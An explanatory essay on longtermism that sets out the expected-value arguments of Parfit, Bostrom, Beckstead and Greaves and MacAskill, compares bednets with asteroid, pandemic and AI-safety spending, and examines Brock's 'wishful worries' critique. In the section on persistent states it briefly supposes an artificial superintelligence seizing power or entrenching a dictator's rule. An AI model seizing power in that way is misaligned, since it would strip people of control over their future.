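# Longtermist Arguments for Putting Far-Future Risks First, and the "Wishful Worries" Critique

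## What is the disagreement about?

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the key moral priorities of our time. Some of its defenders go further and put the far future, meaning everything after about a hundred years from now, ahead of the suffering of people alive today. Their critics think this is a serious mistake. For example, a donor might have to choose between buying bednets, which protect sleeping children from the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and funding work on something that will probably never happen but could kill everyone, such as a very large asteroid impact.

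Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, by the World Health Organization's estimate in *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026), and nets are among the cheapest known ways of preventing such deaths. In May 2026 the charity evaluator GiveWell approved a grant of $276 million towards 92 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) gives the expected result as 67,000 deaths averted, or about $4,100 each. (The true cost is somewhat higher, since the grant covers only part of the expense of handing the nets out.)

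A donor who pays for a better asteroid telescope, by contrast, will almost certainly save no one. The philosopher Nick Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) cites an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres across has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth in a given century. Many scientists think an impact of that size killed off the dinosaurs. Astronomers have already tracked the vast majority of the large asteroids nearby, so the remaining risk is even smaller. A longtermist may still think the telescope is the better use of the money.

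### Expected value and existential risk

The reasoning starts from expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying £300, which has an expected value of £3. The same calculation applies to lives. Suppose one programme will certainly save ten people, while a gamble has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 lives in expectation, twice as many as the safe programme, even though it has a 99% chance of failing.

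Suppose a project cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About eight billion people are alive, so the project saves 8,000 of them in expectation. At GiveWell's price, saving 8,000 people with nets costs about $33 million. A donor who counts only people alive today should therefore prefer the project only if it costs less than that (setting aside that a net usually saves a small child, who has more years to lose). A donor who also counts everyone who would be born later if humanity survives will pay more. How much more depends on how many future people the donor expects, and longtermists expect a very large number.

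The bednet figure is also an expected value. GiveWell estimates, in *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, that half of the 92 million nets would have been distributed without the grant, and nobody will ever be able to identify the children who lived because of the other half. But the programme has millions of separate chances to help someone, so if the estimate is sound, the actual number of deaths averted should be close to it. Spending on asteroid risk would either prevent a catastrophe or save nobody, and it would almost certainly save nobody. Whether a donor should treat the two figures alike is one of the hardest questions in the dispute.

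An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss includes futures in which people survive but can never recover what they lost, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that no one can overthrow. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, provided the survivors rebuilt. Longtermists think this distinction matters enormously, for reasons that go back to the 1980s.

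The bednet donor and the asteroid donor often come from the same movement, effective altruism, whose members try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with the time and money they have. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, describes Beckstead as a former summer analyst at GiveWell who had just joined the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on existential risk. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is paying $212 million of the 2026 bednet grant and also supports longtermist work.

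### Where the argument came from

The British philosopher Derek Parfit set out the central comparison near the end of a long book on ethics and personal identity. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people in the world.
3. A nuclear war that kills all of them.

Nobody disputes that a war killing 99% of people is worse than peace, or that extinction is worse still. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. He thought most people would say the first, and if only deaths count they are right, because it involves 99 times as many. Parfit himself believed that killing the last 1% made by far the greater difference.

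His reason was the length of time at stake. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, the 5,000 years or so of civilization to date would take up about 0.4 seconds. A war that killed 99% of humanity would still leave the rest of the day, but this assumes that the survivors would rebuild.

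Parfit thought one could agree without being a utilitarian. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would regret the loss of future happiness. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness could reach the same verdict because they care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, where the highest achievements probably lie ahead. But Parfit conceded that he had found no satisfactory theory of choices that determine who will ever exist, and he called the missing theory "Theory X". Extinction raises this problem because the people it prevents from being born never exist to be worse off.

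Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, put numbers on the loss. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, began with the cost of delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, a settled supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. With lives of about a century, every second of delay in settling it then costs more than ten trillion lives that people could have lived. (Bostrom's figure rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second if computers can run simulated minds.)

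Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed, even though this argument seems to favour developing technology faster. He summarized his advice as "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could bring settlement forward by years or decades at most. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

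Bostrom also considered what follows if we leave out the trillions of possible future people. On a person-affecting view, we have obligations only to people who exist or will exist, and it is not bad in itself if a happy person is never born. Extinction would then matter because it would cut about 40 years from each of the six billion lives in progress in 2003. Bostrom considered that broadly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease: very important, but not completely dominating. He saw no easy answer on this view about where to direct one's efforts, and a donor could reasonably keep buying bed nets. He thought the calculation might change again if some people already alive could live long enough to enjoy a settled universe.

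Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom offered a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to make an "OK outcome" as likely as possible. An OK outcome is any future without an existential catastrophe. As Beckstead quotes it, the rule applies when people act from "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", so it covers a donor who simply wants to do as much good as possible but does not forbid anyone to look after a sick parent or repay a debt.

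Beckstead finished his dissertation at Rutgers University the same year, and its thesis is broader than Bostrom's. He argues that what matters most, from a global perspective, is the course that humanity's descendants take over millions, billions and even trillions of years. He assumes that humanity has at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Its expected future is then at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion = 10 billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 years, or a hundred centuries, to that expectation. By comparison, making this century go twice as well as it otherwise would for people alive now adds the value of one extra century. If future centuries are on average at least as good as this one, the cut in risk is worth at least a hundred times as much.

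The comparison depends almost entirely on the two 1% figures, which Beckstead defended as reasonable minimums but could not measure. He acknowledged that it also leaves out what he called ripple effects. For example, a child who does not go blind grows up to work, teach and invent, which affects other people in turn. Beckstead thought these effects might be large, and he did not claim that work on extinction would still do much more good once they were included. He considered only how good the consequences would be, not what people owe each other. He was not highly confident in the thesis, but he thought it could well be true and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

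People who agree that the far future matters most also disagree about what to do for it. Beckstead, for example, disagreed with Bostrom about maxipok. He argued that a small improvement in moral values or political institutions might last for a very long time without preventing any catastrophe, and might be easier to bring about. His example was the framing of the United States Constitution, because people could foresee that its effects would last, though not what they would be in detail. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) renews this objection and adds that maxipok would be right if likely futures split sharply in value, with little in between.

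### Three claims under one name

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who name Bostrom and Beckstead as precedents, made the argument more rigorous in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). The word "strong" distinguishes their claim from weaker ones. People who argue about longtermism often treat three claims as one, though a donor could accept one without accepting the next.

The most modest claim is that future people matter. Burying poison where it will kill a child in 2150 is wrong, even though the child's grandparents are not yet born. Few people on either side would deny this, but it does not settle where the donor's money should go, because future people might matter a great deal even if nobody could predictably do anything for them.

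Longtermism proper is the further claim that the long-term future is one key priority. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast it with familiar appeals to plan for climate change or poverty over decades or perhaps a century, because longtermists consider effects thousands or even millions of years away. A society can have several key priorities, so a donor who accepts longtermism in this sense might give half the money to each cause, or give all of it to nets because plenty of other people are already watching for asteroids.

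Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describe strong longtermism, roughly, as the view that what matters most about anything we do now is its "impact on the far future". Only this view puts present problems second. When the donor compares the nets with the telescope, the difference they make after the next hundred years should normally decide the matter, although a death from malaria is still important. The nets could still be the better choice on those terms if their far-future ripple effects were good enough.

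Critics object that worrying about remote catastrophes is a luxury that takes attention and money away from people who are suffering now. Some borrow the historian David C. Brock's phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems that it would be nice to have.

Part of that complaint is about what kind of problem extinction is and whether Brock's phrase fits it. Another part is the factual question of whether money and time spent on extinction would otherwise have gone to malaria. The answer would not settle whether longtermists are right about the value of the future, since they could be right and still have done harm in the present, or wrong without having diverted any money. Whether they are right depends on whether a tiny chance of an enormous good should outweigh a near-certain benefit, whether the good is as large as Bostrom's and Beckstead's figures make it, and whether a child with malaria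 has a claim on the donor that a person who may never exist does not have. Even if longtermists are wrong on all of these points, the donor might still have a reason to pay for the telescope, because an asteroid impact would also threaten the eight billion people alive today. The choice would then depend on the size of the risk and the price of reducing it.

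## How does a large future come to outweigh present suffering?

Beckstead compared centuries with one another, whereas Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare lives per $100 in their 2021 working paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. A donor can therefore set their figures for asteroid telescopes beside GiveWell's for bednets. The argument works only if the future is very large in expectation, people can pay now for something whose effects on that future will not fade, and a life in the year 100,000 counts for as much as a life today.

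### The claim and the condition behind it

Greaves and MacAskill mainly defend a claim they call axiological strong longtermism. "Axiological" means that the claim concerns which options are better, and leaves open what anyone has a duty to do. (They make a separate argument about duty.) It applies to the most important decisions that people face today, and it has two clauses:

1. Any option that comes close to being the best overall also comes close to being the best for the far future.
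2. Any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

If the first clause is true, a donor can draw up a shortlist by looking at far-future effects alone. The second clause adds that those effects make up most of the good the shortlisted options do. The first clause could be true without the second if, for example, nets were the best buy for both periods but most of their benefit came within the century.

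"Good" here means expected good, given what the donor knows at the time, compared with wasting the money. The important decisions are how a society or a private donor spends money that could go to any cause, and how someone chooses a career.

Greaves and MacAskill derive both clauses from a single condition, the benefit ratio. It holds when the most good anyone can do for the far future, without harming the near future on balance, is many times the most good anyone can do for the near future. Suppose the ratio is exactly ten, and call the best available near-future benefit one unit. Some option then offers ten units in the far future at no net cost to the present, so the best option overall must be worth at least ten. An option within 10% of the best is worth at least nine. At most one of those nine units can fall in the near future, because no option offers more than that, so at least eight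 fall in the far future. That gives the second clause, with far-future benefits at least eight times the near-future ones. It also gives the first, since eight units is 80% of the ten available. (The first clause needs one restriction. Some option that harms people now might do even more for the far future, and the proof sets such options aside.)

Greaves and MacAskill need only one far-future project that does much more good per dollar than the most that money can do in the near future. They base that near-future limit on bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. GiveWell's 2026 grant works out at nearly the same rate, 0.024 lives per $100. The limit is rough, because a more speculative project might save lives for less money. They also leave out campaigns for farmed animals, which might do more good per dollar, to avoid comparing species. They think that even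 a much higher limit would change little.

They also count only the effects of bed nets within the century. Bed nets might also be the most cost-effective way to improve the far future, but Greaves and MacAskill think that would be a suspicious coincidence.

### Why some effects would last

The predictable effects of most actions shrink over time. Someone who pays for a village well can foresee who will drink from it next year, but not its effects in the year 3000. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. If the expected difference between two options shrinks fast enough, near-future effects will usually determine which is better, however many people live later. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this is true of some decisions.

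The reply from Greaves and colleagues, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, depends on what they call persistent states. A persistent state is a set of possible conditions of the world. Once the world enters the set, we should expect it to stay there for an extremely long time. The paper compares the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green. While the ball is on the grass, it rolls back and forth, so knowing about a nudge now barely helps you predict where it will be in an hour. If the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. An action can have lasting expected effects if the world might soon settle into one of two persistent states, one is much better than the other, and the action changes the odds.

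Extinction is the clearest example of a lasting outcome, since humans are very unlikely to evolve a second time. But the argument also requires survival to last. If humanity escaped one catastrophe but died out in another a few centuries later, preventing the first would have added only those few centuries. Greaves and MacAskill expect humanity to last a very long time after escaping such a catastrophe, but critics who expect the danger to stay high disagree.

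They also describe persistent states in which humanity survives. Their main example is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. Such a system might seize power, or a dictator might use one to crush all opposition and then hand power to a successor system with the same goals. Software does not age and copies easily, so the regime might last as long as civilization does. Either future could contain an enormous population. A person who sees no loss in happy people never being born has little far-future reason to prevent extinction, but can still care whether the people who will exist anyway live well or badly.

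### How many people the future might hold

Greaves and MacAskill need an expected number of future people to value a cut in extinction risk. Most of their figures come from a companion study, Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). Newberry begins with the case in which humanity never leaves Earth. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, which would be surprising if natural disasters often wiped out species like ours. We should expect at least another 87,000 years based on that record alone, and mammal species typically last between one and ten million years. Newberry settles on a million years, or 10,000 centuries. With 11 billion people in each century, the level the United Nations projects for 2100, that makes about 100 trillion lives, or 10¹⁴.

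The other scenarios scale this estimate up in proportion to the energy available. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so Newberry supposes that a fully settled Solar System could support about two billion times as many people. Settling the Milky Way, which has more than a hundred billion stars, would multiply the total again. Digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, could need much less energy than human bodies. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and at that rate 1% of the Sun's output would power roughly 10²³ minds.

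| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

(The numbers are very rough. Newberry's text puts a settled Solar System at about 25 million centuries, so the two different durations for it in the table seem to come from rounding.)

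The largest scenario in a table like this accounts for almost all of the expected number of lives. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.01% to the Milky Way without digital minds and the other 99.99% to the first row. The Milky Way scenario contributes 0.0001 × 10³⁶ = 10³² lives to the average, while the first row contributes only about 10¹⁴. Likewise, a one-in-a-billion chance of the last row contributes as much as certainty about the row above it.

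Even a 50% chance that humanity dies out tomorrow only halves the expected number of future people, while a small chance of a very large future can multiply it. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of someone who expects ten billion people a century for a million years. If that person then allows a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for a hundred million years, the expected number rises a hundredfold. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how much probability someone gives to the largest possible futures, which nobody can test.

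Greaves and MacAskill recognize the problem and use much smaller numbers than the table would allow. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which is equivalent to assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of the settled Solar System without digital minds and no chance of anything larger. They think any reasonable estimate is at least that high. They also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸, which needs only a one-in-a-billion chance of the same scenario, and a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, which assumes no space settlement or digital minds.

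They defend the main estimate by pointing out that there is no known scientific obstacle to settling space. They also ask whether learning that our descendants had spread across many solar systems would surprise us as much as winning the lottery. This is a fair challenge to anyone who puts the chance at zero, but it helps much less in choosing a number, because the lack of a known obstacle is compatible with one chance in ten or one in a million. The scenarios also require more than settlement. In Newberry's, our descendants fill the Solar System to the limit of its energy supply and stay for billions of years.

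### From a cut in risk to lives per $100

The rest is multiplication, with future people in place of the eight billion alive today.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next hundred years, now that astronomers have tracked nearly all the big ones. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that advance warning would reduce that risk by 5% because people could try to deflect the asteroid or stockpile food. Together, these figures give a 1 in 300 billion chance that advance warning would prevent human extinction. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost at most about $1.2 billion.

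The 1%, the 5% and the cost come from Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021). Greaves and MacAskill think the two percentages are fairly conservative. Newberry is more cautious and calls the 5% a placeholder. Scientists do not agree that even a very large asteroid could kill everyone, so Newberry treats the value of preventing extinction by detecting asteroids as a "tentative upper bound".

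For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill draw on a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to estimate the risk of extinction over a century. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill exclude the method that gave the highest estimate, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves considered flawed, and average the other two to get about 1 in 22,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that spending $250 billion on health systems around the world would reduce the risk by at least 1%. Applied to the 1 in 22,000 estimate, this lowers the probability of extinction by at least about 1 in 2.2 million. Such spending may well be an inefficient way to reduce extinction risk, since most of it would go to ordinary public health, and a programme aimed at the worst pandemics might do better.

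With 10²⁴ future people, the asteroid search is worth 10²⁴ ÷ 300 billion, or about 3.3 trillion lives. Spread over $1.2 billion, that is roughly 300,000 lives per $100. The same calculation for pandemics gives roughly 200 million lives per $100.

The AI example has the least evidence behind it and gives the largest result. Greaves and MacAskill say there are no hard data on what AI safety work achieves. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, well below the median answer of 5% in a survey of AI researchers. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, which would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000.

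| Lives per $100 | At 10²⁴ future people | At 10¹⁸ | At 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

### What rests on space settlement

How small could the future be before nets win? Spent on nets at $4,000 a life, the $1.2 billion for asteroids would save 300,000 people. A cut in risk of 1 in 300 billion matches that if there are 300,000 × 300 billion = 9 × 10¹⁶ people still to come. The $250 billion for pandemics would save 62.5 million people through nets, and 62.5 million × 2.2 million comes to about 1.4 × 10¹⁴. (Nobody could really spend $250 billion on nets at that price. At the present rate, 62.5 million deaths is about a century of malaria. Greaves and MacAskill assume a constant price anyway, which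 favours the nets.)

The asteroid figure is 900 times the Earth-only row of the table. Reaching it without leaving the planet or building digital minds would require ten billion people to live on Earth each century for 900 million years, nearly as long as the planet will stay habitable. The case for the telescope therefore depends on the more exotic futures, but they can be very improbable, since a one in eleven billion chance of a settled Solar System is enough.

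Newberry considers "an extremely conservative reader" who gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of filling the Solar System and no chance of going further, and reports 10²⁸ expected lives. The listed inputs give only about 10²³, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10²⁷ lives comes to that number and the digital minds add almost nothing. Even so, 10²³ is a million times the number needed for the asteroid search.

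The comparison is much closer for pandemics, where the break-even population is only 1.4 times the Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁴. Thornley's *Summary*, a digest of the argument, reaches that estimate by supposing a 0.1% chance that ten billion people a century live on Earth for the full billion years. Anyone who raises that chance to 0.14% should prefer pandemic preparedness to nets, even if no one ever lives beyond Earth. But at the lowest published estimate of pandemic risk, the break-even population rises to about 4 × 10¹⁵, and the Earth-only estimate favors nets.

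For AI, the break-even is 25 billion people, fewer than would live in the next three centuries at ten billion a century. The comparison therefore hardly depends on a huge future. It depends almost entirely on whether $1 billion would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000. The asteroid risk is the best measured of the three risks, but the case for reducing it requires people to live in space or in computers. The AI case could hold without either, though it depends on two numbers that nobody has measured.

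Different inputs can also change whether reducing the same risk saves lives more cheaply than nets do. Greaves and colleagues cite an older proposal for a $20 billion asteroid deflection system that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, the system would save 50 million lives at $400 each, a tenth of the price of nets. With the same 10¹⁴ people, the asteroid search in the table costs about $3.6 million a life. The older estimate was based on a much higher risk of impact, and on the assumptions that every such impact would wipe out humanity and that the system would stop half of them.

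Newberry gives another figure for finding the remaining asteroids, just under $1,800 per life if humanity stays on Earth, but it leaves out the 1% chance that an impact would kill everyone and the 5% chance of preventing it. Including both multiplies the cost per life by 2,000, which brings it back to $3.6 million.

Past asteroid searches look more cost-effective, because untracked asteroids were a larger danger then. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the searches saved 0.05 lives per $100 even on the restricted estimate, twice as many as bed nets. But they use a cost of $71 million up to 2012. Newberry puts the total to date at about $600 million, which would raise the cost per life to about $18,000.

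### How far the argument survives other assumptions

Greaves and MacAskill claim that the benefit ratio holds even at 10¹⁴ future people. Among the things a donor could fund today, only the AI example supports this. They consider a sceptic who rejects that example too, putting the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.001% and the chance that $1 billion would prevent it at 0.001%. With 10¹⁴ people to come, AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100, far fewer than nets. Greaves and MacAskill find this combination of assumptions unreasonable, though they admit that the issue is contentious.

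If the future holds 10¹⁴ people, bed nets do more expected good than safety research if $1 billion of that research cuts the risk by less than 1 in 400 million. That threshold is 1/4,000 of the reduction Greaves and MacAskill assume, but a donor who suspects that most safety research achieves nothing might reasonably expect so little.

They argue that a donor who distrusts all of these numbers could still pay for research to improve them, and that a society could invest the money and wait for a better opportunity. A critic who appeals to ignorance would then have to show that nothing available now does much for the far future, and that more research or time would be very unlikely to reveal anything that does. This makes the argument harder to refute, but it assumes that research could settle questions such as how likely humanity is to fill the Solar System, and that whoever controls the money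 in a hundred years will act on the answer.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on counting a future life as much as a present one. Economists often discount the future, so that a benefit counts for a little less with each year of delay. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount on welfare itself would defeat their argument. Suppose there are ten billion lives a century, or 100 million a year. With a discount of 1% a year, an endless stream of them is worth only 100 million ÷ 0.01, or ten billion present lives, which is too few even for the AI example.

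Greaves and colleagues reply with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two in a hundred years. It seems clear that we should save the two. Discounting money makes sense because people will probably be richer later, so an extra pound will matter less to them, but torture hurts as much in one century as in another. Most moral philosophers agree, but economists are more divided. Only 38% of the specialists in one survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite favoured a discount rate of zero for wellbeing.

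Greaves and MacAskill list the weakest points of their case as the cost-effectiveness figures, whether anyone can foresee far-future effects well enough to act on them, and whether expected value is a good guide when the probabilities are tiny. For example, a private donor who gives $10,000 to the asteroid search lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 36 quadrillion, if the effect is proportional to the size of the gift.

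### The next dollar and the rest of the money

Even if the figures are right and the next $100 does more good spent against pandemics than on bed nets, this does not tell us where the next trillion dollars should go. If the argument is sound, it supports a modest conclusion that Greaves and Tarsney call minimal longtermism. On this view, it is extremely important for the sake of the far future that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers put significantly more resources into reducing existential risks from technology.

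Expansive longtermism makes the much stronger claim that there are very many ways to improve the far future, and that far-future effects determine which option is best in nearly every choice anyone faces. It also holds that this would remain true for decades even if more than half of the world's income were spent on improving the far future.

Greaves and Tarsney take no firm position on the wider view, but they find the arguments for it much more speculative. A transport minister planning a bus network cannot give the money to AI safety researchers instead, so the usual argument does not apply to the minister's decision. A defender of the wider view might answer that almost everything people do slightly affects economic growth, education or some other condition that matters in the long run. Even a nutritious breakfast makes someone a little more productive. If the future is large enough,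 such effects might matter more than how the breakfast tastes. Greaves and Tarsney call this reasoning suggestive but inconclusive, because the effects might be too weak to matter unless the stakes are astronomical.

Extra spending on a problem usually achieves less as people solve the easier parts. Greaves and Tarsney consider a simple model in which each doubling of the budget buys the same improvement, so the value of an extra dollar halves each time the budget doubles. They suppose that the world spends about $1 billion a year on existential risk, or 0.001% of its income, and that an extra dollar there does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year. Once the budget has grown tenfold, to 0.01% of world income, an extra dollar does the same amount of good in either place.

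Giving everyone in the world $500 a year would take 4% of world income, which is 400 times 0.01%. The best split in this model keeps that 400-to-one ratio between ordinary consumption and risk reduction, so risk reduction should get slightly less than 0.25% of world income. If the advantage starts at 10,000 to one instead, the best split gives about 71% to risk reduction and leaves each person about $3,570 a year to live on.

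With 10²⁴ future people, the pandemic example beats bed nets by several billion to one. At that ratio, the same model would leave each person less than a cent a year to live on, and everyone would starve, including the people working on pandemics. So either returns fall much faster than the model assumes, or the ratio is far too high. Greaves and MacAskill say in a footnote that they are not sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of world income already went to the best long-term projects.

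Greaves and Tarsney describe two societies that might result from taking the far future as seriously as possible. In the first, most people work in asteroid defence, AI safety and counterterrorism, live on rice and beans, and have very little health care or art. In the second, there are soon few useful ways left to spend money directly on existential risk, and the best way to protect the future is then to have competent governments and a prosperous, well-educated population. They think the first society is somewhat less plausible, because people would burn out or rebel long before reaching it. A donor can therefore accept the whole argument about how to spend the next $100 and still want most of the world's money to be spent on people alive now.

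## What did David Brock mean by "wishful worries"?

The phrase "wishful worries" comes from an essay that David C. Brock wrote for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* in 2019. Critics who would not give even the next $100 to work on extinction risk sometimes borrow it. Brock is a historian of computing and microelectronics, and the Computer History Museum's profile *David C. Brock* lists him as the museum's director of curatorial affairs. Science writer John Horgan quotes the key passages of the essay in Scientific American's *Premature Freak-Outs about Techno-Enhancement*. In those passages, Brock discusses the ethics of enhancing human minds and bodies and does not mention longtermism or extinction.

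Horgan gives no title for the essay. It is probably "Our Censors, Ourselves", a review of Sarah T. Roberts's book about content moderators, who review violent and abusive posts for social media companies and decide which to remove. ArtsJournal's *Facebook, Google, And Twitter Need Constant Moderation, But There's A Human Cost* (2019) links to a *Los Angeles Review of Books* piece on that subject, published on 25 July 2019, but does not name its author. If this is the right essay, Brock was contrasting imaginary dilemmas with a job that was already harming the people who did it.

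### Problems it would be nice to have

As Horgan quotes him, Brock defined wishful worries as "problems that it would be nice to have". He gave three examples. If biotechnology lets people live dramatically longer, how will they avoid boredom? If brain technology turns some people into virtual superheroes, what ethical dilemmas will they face? And how can anyone keep a secret once technology makes telepathy possible?

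Each question assumes that a wish has already come true. People would have to live for two hundred years before they could be bored in their third century, and most people who are dying at sixty would gladly accept that boredom. The problem is a side effect of something good that is probably worth having anyway.

Brock's definition leaves open whether the technology will ever work. A lottery winner's tax bill is a nice problem to have, but it is still real. However, all three of his examples depend on inventions that did not exist in 2019, and "wishful" recalls wishful thinking, which means believing something because you would like it to be true. Readers can therefore easily read the phrase as an accusation that the problem is both trivial and imaginary.

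Brock contrasted these worries with what he called "actual agonies". In the part of his list that Horgan quotes, he named the collapse of the ecological systems "on which human civilization depends", growing inequality under global capitalism, and the rise of fascistic movements that combine racism, misogyny and climate denial. He added that it was perhaps no wonder that many people "would rather think about the ethics of sex robots".

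That last remark is a guess about psychology. Thinking about sex robots is more fun than thinking about dying ecosystems, so people may do it to escape. Horgan sympathizes, and admits that he escapes from the world's troubles into quantum mechanics and *Star Trek*. But neither of them offers evidence that people who gave up such puzzles would spend the time on ecology or inequality. They might choose other entertainment instead. The claim that speculative problems distract people from real ones needs that evidence.

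The list of agonies also fits poorly with how later critics use it. Ecological collapse on the scale Brock describes would itself be a catastrophic risk. He thought the collapse had already begun, but much of the damage would fall on people not yet born, so he was not asking readers to ignore the future or threats to civilization. A longtermist could agree with him that telepathic privacy is a silly worry and ecological collapse a serious one. They would probably disagree about what to ask next, because a longtermist would want to know whether humanity could recover.

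The part of Brock's list that Horgan quotes does not include malaria. A donor who buys bednets is responding to an actual agony in the ordinary sense of the words, but Brock's examples are political and ecological problems that no one can fix at about $4,100 a life. His essay doesn't help that donor choose between nets and, say, a campaign against inequality.

### Horgan's complaint about feasibility

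Horgan had been annoyed for years that people who worry about the ethics of a new technology often exaggerate what it can do. He had tried calling this "premature ethical fretting", which he found clunky, before he came across Brock's phrase. He sees the problem in discussions of psychiatric drugs, genetic engineering, brain implants and artificial intelligence.

Brock thinks critics can mislead the public more than enthusiasts do. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, so readers expect them to play down the technical obstacles. A critic who warns about the same technology seems to have no reason to oversell it, so readers are more likely to believe that it works.

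Horgan's first case is Prozac, an antidepressant the drug company Eli Lilly introduced in the late 1980s. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer claimed that the drug could make people "better than well", and worried that people who were always happy might not be fully human. Horgan suspects that many readers ignored the book's philosophical questions and asked for the drug. He argues that Prozac works no better than older antidepressants, which he says barely outperform placebos. Many psychiatrists would call that too harsh, but Horgan's argument requires only that Prozac did not make healthy people permanently happy.

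He tells a similar story about designer babies. In *Remaking Eden* (1998), the biologist Lee Silver warned that if only the rich could afford genetic enhancement, humanity might split into two species, the "GenRich" and the "Naturals". These fears returned in 2017, when scientists reported finding genes associated with intelligence, and again with the gene-editing method CRISPR. Horgan replies that scientists had still not firmly linked any cognitive trait to specific genes. A recent study had found that CRISPR caused serious side effects in the cells of human embryos, and the nine gene therapies that American regulators had approved were mostly for rare physical disorders.

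The debate about brain chips is older. José Delgado, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1969 that implants would help to eliminate war and crime, but he and others also warned that tyrants might use them to control people's thoughts. In 2003, President George W. Bush's council on bioethics asked whether someone who downloaded a physics textbook into their brain would really know physics. Horgan points out that scientists would first have to decode how the brain represents information, which is arguably the hardest problem in science. The only clear success he recognizes is the cochlear implant, which restores hearing by sending signals from a microphone to the auditory nerve.

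The textbook question fits Brock's definition. Some of Horgan's other examples do not, since nobody would think it nice to live under a tyrant with mind-control chips or to be one of Silver's Naturals. Horgan includes them because he mainly objects to the false premise, whereas Brock's definition is about how welcome the problem would be. A worry can have either fault without the other. For example, a lottery winner's tax bill is a welcome problem that is also real. The tyrant's chips would be dreadful, but they are a long way off if Horgan is right about the neuroscience.

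Horgan's three cases show that ethical debate can run decades ahead of the technology, but not how often this happens, because he chose technologies that had disappointed people. A fair test would also include warnings about technologies that later worked, and would measure how many of the early worries proved useful.

The column also includes a short passage about AI that is more relevant to the dispute over extinction. Horgan suspects that Elon Musk, whom he calls "crazy-like-a-fox", warns about superintelligent machines to promote his own investments in AI. Horgan offers no evidence for this, and even if he is right about Musk's motives, the warning could still be true. The example also fits Brock's phrase poorly, because a machine that threatens humanity would not be a nice problem to have.

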